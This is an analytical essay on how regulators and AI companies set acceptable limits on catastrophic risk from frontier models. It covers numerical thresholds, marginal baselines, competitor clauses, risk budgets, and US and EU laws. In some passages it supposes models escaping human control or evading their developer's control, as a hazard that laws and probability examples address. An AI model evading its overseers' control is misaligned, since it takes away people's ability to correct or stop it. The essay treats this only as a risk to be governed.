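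This is a serious problem for applying Stuart Russell's limit of a 1-in-100-million chance of extinction a year to AI. If a company's safety argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the company would have to show that the yearly chance of extinction was below 1 in 100,000 even if the argument was flawed. It is hard to see what evidence could show that today.

### Should the limits be numbers at all?

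Supporters of explicit numbers can accept most of this. They argue that companies are already deciding how much risk to take, and that a number fixed in advance lets other people see that decision and compare it with other decisions. Without a number, a limit can be almost meaningless. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance because the only limit it implied was that a model should not cause "severe public safety risks".

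The main argument against numerical limits is that risk estimates are too poor to compare with them. Besides the lack of past incidents, Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is split between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the engineers who warned against launching the Challenger space shuttle had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing also has consequences, people have to work with rough probabilities. This is a convincing argument for using estimates, but it doesn't show that a poor estimate should decide whether a risk is acceptable.

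A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to report low estimates. In the worked case, a company could do this by replacing just one expert. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that the effect of any one answer is less obvious. A regulator could also make its own estimate.

Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. "One in a million" sounds more scientific than "very unlikely", even if both come from the same guess. Participants quoted in *Insights from the AI Action Summit* warned that numbers can conceal value judgements. For example, the choice between the mean and the median looks like a technical detail, but it decides whether the public bears the risk.

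Critics also think the comparison with nuclear power and aviation is misleading. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers in those industries can usually specify how a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

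Khlaaf and Myers West draw nearly the opposite lesson from those industries. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have abandoned established safety goals and replaced them with vague ones of their own. In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk to tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a system meets that target. For example, the strictest standard "safety integrity level" allows a protective system to fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead claim, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technologists should measure risks and let others decide which to accept.

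The critics are right that a company shouldn't set its own limit and then judge whether it has met it. Their approach also suits AI with a defined job, such as software that shuts down a reactor, because engineers can specify what counts as a failure. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that might help a stranger make a weapon, because the chatbot has no fixed task whose failure rate anyone could measure. The older industries were also less orderly than the critics suggest. American nuclear regulators, for example, picked a round number for their safety goals and have never used it to license reactors.

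Koessler and colleagues take a middle position, that numbers should inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, run further tests, or get permission to continue. In the worked case, the 1% mean would lead the company to investigate the tenth expert's reasons before releasing the model.

This seems the best use of numerical limits for now, but a company could easily note the number and continue as before. To prevent that, a regulator would have to decide beforehand who picks the experts, how to combine their answers and what must happen when the result is above the limit.

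### How much the new risk models help

Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve the estimates by breaking disasters into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do, with and without AI. For a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, nine human experts estimated how much AI would change these figures. The researchers then compared their answers with those of experts simulated by an AI model.

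The two groups mostly agreed on the probability of completing each step, with average differences of 6% or less. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times higher. The human estimates were also so skewed that their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, which means the choice of average matters here too. Uncertainty grew as the assumed AI became more capable, which makes it harder to set limits on future models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

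New evidence can then change the estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting limits with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of different steps so that a test result for one step updates the whole estimate. Evidence about individual steps is valuable because years without a disaster change the estimate very slowly. If the regulator in the worked case gave all ten experts equal weight at first, then reduced the tenth expert's weight after each year without a disaster, the mean estimate would take about 45 years to fall below the limit.

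Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn companies' capability thresholds into expected harm. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that to keep a model on the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from adding more than $1 billion a year to that cost, its developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. But that figure depends on the researchers' guesses about attackers and safeguards. It also depends on the estimated cost of cybercrime. With everything else unchanged, the target would be about 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and about 0.75% if it costs $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

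These models have therefore helped more to show where the uncertainty lies than to reduce it. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report that there is still no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI. The EU's code of practice requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods but doesn't define them.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for cyberattacks that doesn't depend on their dollar estimates. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both models came out in April, three months before the proposal.

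## Is it enough that each new model adds little risk?

Many companies look only at how much risk a new model adds, because the total risk from AI is so hard to estimate. They use a marginal criterion, which limits the added risk, rather than an absolute criterion, which limits the total. The added risk is measured against a baseline, meaning a description of the world without the new model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because testers can compare two models even when nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster.

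### One model, four baselines

The choice of baseline can determine whether a release is allowed. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a specific biological attack, and a company wants to release a model that would bring that chance to 0.40%. In the table for this invented case, each row includes the tools in the rows above it.

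| What attackers can already use | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the new model, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.10% | 0.30 | fails |
| Internet search | 0.15% | 0.25 | fails |
| The company's previous model | 0.34% | 0.06 | passes |
| A competitor's latest model | 0.39% | 0.01 | passes |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row. An absolute limit of 0.3% would give a different kind of answer, because the world would already be over it before the release.

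Companies use several of these baselines. Amazon's February 2025 framework compares a model with public research and tools such as internet search, while Microsoft's also includes existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes the most dangerous models already on the market. Readers can't interpret a claim that a model adds little risk unless they know the baseline.

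### The case for looking at the margin

Much of the case for judging models by their marginal risk comes from the debate over open-weight models. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing such models with closed models and with older technology such as the internet, to isolate the risk that a release adds. If a model only repeats instructions that attackers can find in a library, banning it takes a useful tool from researchers without protecting anyone.

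*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning by recommending standardised evaluations for open-weight models that match the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well behind.

A marginal comparison is also the right way to judge what one decision would achieve. In the last row of the table, blocking the model would lower the yearly risk only from 0.40% to 0.39%. But the small difference doesn't make the remaining 0.39% acceptable, and a regulator that looked only at new releases would never address that remaining risk.

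European transport regulators also use a marginal rule. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Unlike the AI versions, this rule allows no increase in risk. The circumstances also differ, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model is often used alongside existing ones.

### How small increases add up

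Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% over its current level. Twenty such releases could raise the risk to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times its starting level. The regulator would have rejected a single release that raised the risk that much.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, points out that if each model is judged only by the risk it adds, a company can pass by releasing its improvements in smaller steps. The post also notes that total risk rises faster with more developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

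That calculation assumes that each company's increase comes on top of the others'. If ten companies release nearly identical models, the tenth may give attackers almost nothing new. The total risk can also stop rising if society's defences improve. If they cut the risk by 5% between releases, twenty increases of 5% leave it slightly below where it started. But a regulator using a moving baseline wouldn't know whether the total was rising. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

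A fixed baseline prevents this. If the regulator allowed a total increase of 50% over the risk in 2023, eight successive 5% increases would pass and a ninth would fail. However, a company could fail the test because of risk its competitors had already created. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed standards are consistent and clear but could handicap development. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum also warned that marginal assessments could lead to "risk creep".

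### When a competitor is less careful

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to the risk from competitors' models. OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, lets the company weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions: OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach.

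The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company reconsider its recommended security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Stelling and colleagues quote the company's reasoning that, if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would be critical.

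Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's, which it justified by saying that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Its policy no longer promises to keep its own absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other developers do. If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

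Under the policy, competitors can also be a reason for Anthropic to do more. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, Anthropic promises to delay its own work as needed to reach a similar standard. These promises may soon matter, because a model is "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for accelerating AI research, and Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been met.

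### Why companies want these clauses

The companies' main argument is that one developer's safeguards do little good if attackers can use another developer's model. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost matters too, though none of the frameworks mentions it.

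These are reasonable arguments about what a company can achieve alone, but every developer can make them by pointing to the others. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to kill him. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting him there would not have saved him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for his death.

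Companies may also misjudge one another. To use OpenAI's clause properly, a company has to measure a competitor's capabilities, learn which safeguards that competitor uses, and estimate how weakening its own safeguards would affect the total risk. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, so outsiders can easily underestimate them. Suppose two companies each block 99% of dangerous requests and take turns lowering their standards to match what they believe the other is doing. If each estimate is a tenth too low, one company will block less than half of dangerous requests after seven turns.

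OpenAI's promise to remain more protective should prevent that spiral, provided its estimates are right. But one careless company could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If a competitor blocked 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 99% to 51% and still be more protective. It would then answer 49% of those requests instead of 1%, so safety would depend almost entirely on whether OpenAI was right that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

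For misuse, that judgement would be correct only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold, since models can have complementary strengths.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users, and a competitor's equally bad chatbot doesn't make them safer. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. A company that cites a competitor's model should therefore have to show that the danger in question is one that attackers could create just as easily without the company's own model.

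### Dividing up a fixed total

A risk budget removes much of developers' incentive to justify their own risk by citing their competitors'. A regulator sets a total allowed risk and divides it among developers, models or years. Suppose governments agree that all frontier models together may create at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. If ten developers have four models each and the risk is divided equally, each developer is allowed 1 in 100,000 and each model 1 in 400,000.

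Equal shares of the risk budget are easy to calculate but not obviously fair. A model that hospitals use around the world might deserve a larger share than one that writes advertisements. And if the combined risk of existing models already exceeds the budget, developers would have to withdraw some of them or make them safer before anyone could release another.

**New entrants.** If five more developers arrive with four models each and every model keeps a 1-in-400,000 share, the total risk rises to about 1 in 6,700. To stay within the budget, the regulator has to cut every share to 1 in 600,000, so the original developers must reduce their risk by a third even though they did nothing wrong. The regulator could instead reserve part of the budget for newcomers or make them buy shares from existing developers. Selling shares would reward companies that can reduce risk cheaply, but also companies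 that understate their risk and sell the shares they claim not to need.

When a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, that model's share of the risk limit becomes available again. An open-weight model stays in circulation and keeps using its share. Suppose developers release 40 new models every year to replace the previous year's, but 10 of each year's models are open-weight, so they stay in use, and they remain as dangerous as when they came out. By the fifth year, 80 models are in use, and the total risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

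Old models may become less dangerous as defences improve, or more dangerous as people find new ways to use them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow. It would be safer to count, at release, the risk an open-weight model may create over many years, even though this would make such models much harder to approve.

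Limiting each of forty models to a 1-in-400,000 risk of catastrophe keeps the total within a budget of 1 in 10,000 only if each estimate includes every way that model could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers often use similar safeguards, so one trick might defeat them all. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone finds such a trick, and a 1-in-5 chance that a catastrophe follows if they do. The resulting risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the whole budget, but a developer that considered only the flaws specific to its own model would miss it.

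Adding the shared danger to each model's estimate would overstate the total risk, because the regulator would count the same catastrophe forty times. The regulator should estimate that danger once for the whole industry and subtract it from the risk budget before dividing the rest among the models. If the shared danger were 1 in 20,000, it would use up half the budget, and each model's share would fall to 1 in 800,000. The regulator would need to do the same for attacks that combine several models, since testing each model separately would not reveal them.

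### Rockets and satellites

The FAA, which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, used to set separate limits for falling debris, toxic gases and distant blast effects. Each could cause no more than 30 expected casualties per million launches, counting deaths and serious injuries among the public. In 2016 the FAA replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three hazards together.

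Under the old rules, a launch with 50 expected casualties per million from debris and none from the other hazards would have failed, while one with 25 from each hazard would have passed, even though its total was higher. The combined limit fixes this. Companies' separate thresholds for biology, hacking and loss of control can create the same inconsistency, and adding a category can raise the total risk a company accepts without anyone deciding to allow more.

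But the FAA's limit still applies to each launch separately. If every launch were exactly at the limit of 100 expected casualties per million launches, 10 launches a year would add up to 0.001 expected casualties a year, and 1,000 would add up to 0.1.

Limits on the risk from each satellite also fail to cap the total risk. American guidelines generally allow no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance that a satellite falling back to Earth will injure or kill someone. The total risk was small when few satellites came down. But if a company operates 10,000 satellites and replaces each every five years, 2,000 come down every year. If each just met the limit, they would injure or kill someone about once every five years. Many satellites burn up almost completely, so the real figure should be lower, but a limit per satellite doesn't guarantee that. A limit per AI model has the same weakness if companies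 release more models every year.

### Sharing the budget over time

A yearly risk limit of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade. A regulator could instead set the ten-year total and let developers choose when to take that risk. Waiting would make sense if safety research would soon let them provide the same benefits at half the risk.

Developers should be able to save part of their risk allowance for later, but borrowing from future years is much harder to defend. A company might use ten years' allowance on one model and promise to take no more risk until the decade ended. It could then go bankrupt, lobby for a larger budget or cause a catastrophe, and the people it had endangered would have no way to make it offset the extra risk.

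*Marginal risk is BS* mentions the simpler option of limiting how fast the added risk may grow. If the regulator allowed the whole industry a 5% increase each year, the risk would take twenty years to grow 2.65-fold. If it instead allowed 5% for each release, forty releases a year could increase the risk sevenfold in one year. Even with a yearly limit, the total could grow indefinitely, so such a limit could only supplement a fixed maximum.

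### Who could enforce it

A company can limit its own risk, but it can't keep total risk within the budget by itself. Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. If competitors release riskier models during the pause, total risk can still rise.

An enforcer would need to inspect every developer's models, apply one method of estimating risk and block any release that exceeded its share of the acceptable risk. Some of this access may be coming. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and control the pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators could check whether a company's risk estimate was honest, but only a body with legal authority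 could make the company act on it.

Without an international agreement, a national regulator could hold its own developers to their shares of the risk but couldn't enforce the limit on the world's total. Suppose it regulates six of the ten developers and keeps them within their shares, while each of the other four creates ten times its share. The total risk would be 4.6 in 10,000. Shutting down all six domestic developers would reduce it only to 4 in 10,000, still four times the limit. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety.

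## What do current laws treat as catastrophic or acceptable?

A government can enforce a limit on catastrophic risk only if its law contains one. A severity threshold defines which harms a law covers, such as accidents that kill more than 50 people. An acceptance criterion sets how likely those harms may be before a company has to stop. HSE's rule for major industrial sites has both, since under it, it is intolerable for a site to have a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of killing 50 or more people. Most American laws and bills on frontier AI have only the severity threshold.

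Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to 200 deaths in a single attack, in which someone uses its expert advice to release a biological agent. The developer is a large company that knows this figure and believes it. If a chemical plant had the same yearly chance of killing 200 people, its risk would be at least 50 times HSE's limit.

### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

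- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these causes as if each were a catastrophic risk, but the statute requires both the harm and one of the causes. This leaves some gaps. If a criminal directs a model through every step of a cyberattack and 200 hospital patients die, the second cause doesn't apply, because a human was supervising. If a model helps 60 poisoners kill one person each, the deaths aren't covered, because they don't come from a single incident. A fall in share prices never counts as lost property, however large.

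The law also excludes risk from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A third exclusion covers information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI that includes chatbots. This exclusion is a marginal test with a pre-AI baseline, so a company can use it to excuse a model that repeats a textbook, but not one that provides information otherwise available only from a competitor's model.

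The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to matter. A court might therefore read a minimum likelihood into "material". A 1% yearly chance of 200 deaths would surely qualify and a 1-in-a-billion chance probably wouldn't, but nobody knows where between them a court would draw the line. Drawing it would only settle which risks the law covers, and a company could still take a risk that was foreseeable, material and catastrophic.

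The law leaves that decision to the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. This goes further than the Seoul commitments, because a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

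Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the penalty. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more. The developer of the imaginary model could not legally tell the public that the model's risk was negligible while believing it was 1% a year.

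### New York's copy

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition, almost word for word, with the same three causes and the same exclusions. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Legislature's amended text is stricter than California's law in several ways. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with it to operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must include information such as who owns the company and whom the office should contact, but it doesn't have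 to show that the model is safe.

### The tests that disappeared

Two earlier bills did include an acceptance criterion. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

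New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, in the first version of RAISE. The bill would have barred companies from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or of at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. It repealed the original text before the ban had applied. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment also replaced the old definition of critical harm with California's "catastrophic risk".

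No number defines "unreasonable", but American courts have long applied the word. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For the imaginary model, a 1% chance of 200 deaths is 2 expected deaths a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, so the expected harm is $28.4 million a year. If a $5 million classifier would prevent the attack, releasing the model without it looks unreasonable. If the only way to remove the risk is to give up $1 billion worth of medical research, a court might call the risk reasonable. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to $284 million.

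Dropping the test removed a standard that companies did not write themselves. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could also have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt. Victims can still sue for negligence afterwards, because both states' new laws leave other legal duties in place. The threat of lawsuits may be adequate when a company could afford to compensate the families of 200 people, but no company could pay for a million deaths.

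The old tests had weaknesses too. A developer could not have predicted what a judge would consider unreasonable, especially when experts disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. The first version of RAISE also covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The developer of the imaginary model could have argued that an attack with a 1% yearly chance is not probable.

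After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reports that the group recommended putting transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection first, and that SB 53 was an attempt to turn this advice into law. Collecting evidence first is sensible when the risks are so poorly understood, but it means a company can honestly report a 1% risk, follow its own framework and release the model.

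### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which has the same wording and thresholds as California's. Unlike California's law, the draft would make these thresholds part of the test for when the government may block a model.

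Under the procedure described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators, whom the AI company may pay, would examine its models. An evaluator who found a sufficiently serious risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Novara Media, officials would also have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe.

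"Imminent" is the closest the draft comes to an acceptance criterion, and it is a poor one. The imaginary model has less than a 0.1% chance of contributing to the attack in any given month, so a judge would be unlikely to call the danger imminent. If the model stayed in use for 50 years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 40%, yet the government might never be able to block it.

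An earlier draft in Congress used the word "imminent" more cautiously. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that auditors would have had to refer any matter involving imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors. The word determined when an auditor had to make that referral, whereas in Anthropic's draft it would limit when the government could act at all.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists other objections. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least demanding checks.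 The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought people would be safer if Congress did nothing.

There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because a government acting alone could block a company's model to punish its owners. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. But a judge could prevent such punishment while applying a lower standard, such as a substantial chance of catastrophe within a year, and weighing the harm on both sides.

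The draft is also in some tension with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for the government to have more authority to block dangerous models than current law gives it or existing proposals in Congress would.

Anthropic partly gave way to the criticism. It called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the thresholds came directly from California law, but that it might be time to re-evaluate them. The thresholds do come from California law, but that doesn't answer the criticism. California requires a company to plan and report when there is a risk of more than 50 deaths, whereas under the draft the government would have no power to block a model that posed a smaller danger.

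### Three bills in Congress

Congress has other proposals that would let the government block a model. In September, senators were negotiating one that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, three proposals had become the main contenders, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place.

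| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a company needs before release | Binding federal safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | independent organisations | an evaluation, though the government can block dangerous models | no |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | the regulator's approval | through the approval process |
| SAFE AI Act | government evaluators inside the companies | to meet the government's standards | yes |

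Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, from July, as setting uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version removes the provision that would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to how the United States licenses nuclear reactors. A company would have to make its case and get approval before releasing each advanced model, instead of being free to release it unless the government objected. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach.

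Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require some level of human oversight, which could amount to banning fully automated AI research. A separate emergency power would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in the words of Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). "Immediate" has the same problem as "imminent", but here it applies only to emergencies, and the ordinary standards could deal with slower dangers.

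Those standards would take time, however. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop an immediate danger but might have no way to stop a model with a steady 1% yearly risk.

None of the three is known to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. The SAFE AI Act would let a regulator set one later, as American nuclear regulators did with their safety goals. Leaving the number to a regulator seems better than writing it into a statute, because Congress might take years to correct it.

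### "Acceptable" in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "acceptable", but mainly for systems other than frontier models. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps run a medical device. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

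The article doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it sets no limit. In practice, the provider decides first and documents its reasons. For most of the listed uses, it also certifies its own compliance, though national authorities can investigate later. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

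Frontier models fall under separate rules on "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market. The effect can come from the models' reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and unlike California's it can cover damage to rights and democracy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may create such risks. Its provider must assess and mitigate them, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

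The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must define risk tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They may use different acceptance criteria for other systemic risks.

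Each tier must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, both for each danger and overall, and it may develop, release or use the model only if it concludes that they do.

The company must also leave a safety margin for test errors, later improvements to the model and safeguard failures. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and better prompting typically adds 10 points. The company should then treat a model that scores 50% as having reached the tier.

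This makes the Code more demanding than the laws in California and New York, which require a company to describe its thresholds but not to show that the risk below them is acceptable. But under the Code, the company still chooses the tiers, the margin and the meaning of "acceptable". SaferAI found that companies often leave that word undefined.

The Commission's AI Office can challenge a company's choices. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Because neither the Act nor the Code sets a number for acceptable risk, the AI Office would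 have to argue that the company's own criterion was inadequate.

### One model under each text

The table applies each text to the imaginary model. The answers for the three federal bills are less certain, because much would depend on rules that a regulator has not yet written.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Could the company release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | in force | yes, if its own framework allows it and it publishes its assessment |
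| RAISE, as amended | takes effect in January 2027 | yes, on similar terms, after filing a disclosure statement |
| SB 1047 | vetoed | only if the risk was not unreasonable |
| RAISE, first version | repealed | only if the risk was not unreasonable, or the attack was not a "probable consequence" |
| Anthropic's draft | under revision | almost certainly, because the danger is not imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | proposed | yes, unless the government blocked it |
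| MONITOR Act | proposed | only with approval |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | only if it met federal standards, once they applied |
| AI Act, Article 9 | proposed delay | the article doesn't apply unless the model is part of a high-risk system |
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary | only if the company judged the risk acceptable, subject to challenge by the AI Office |

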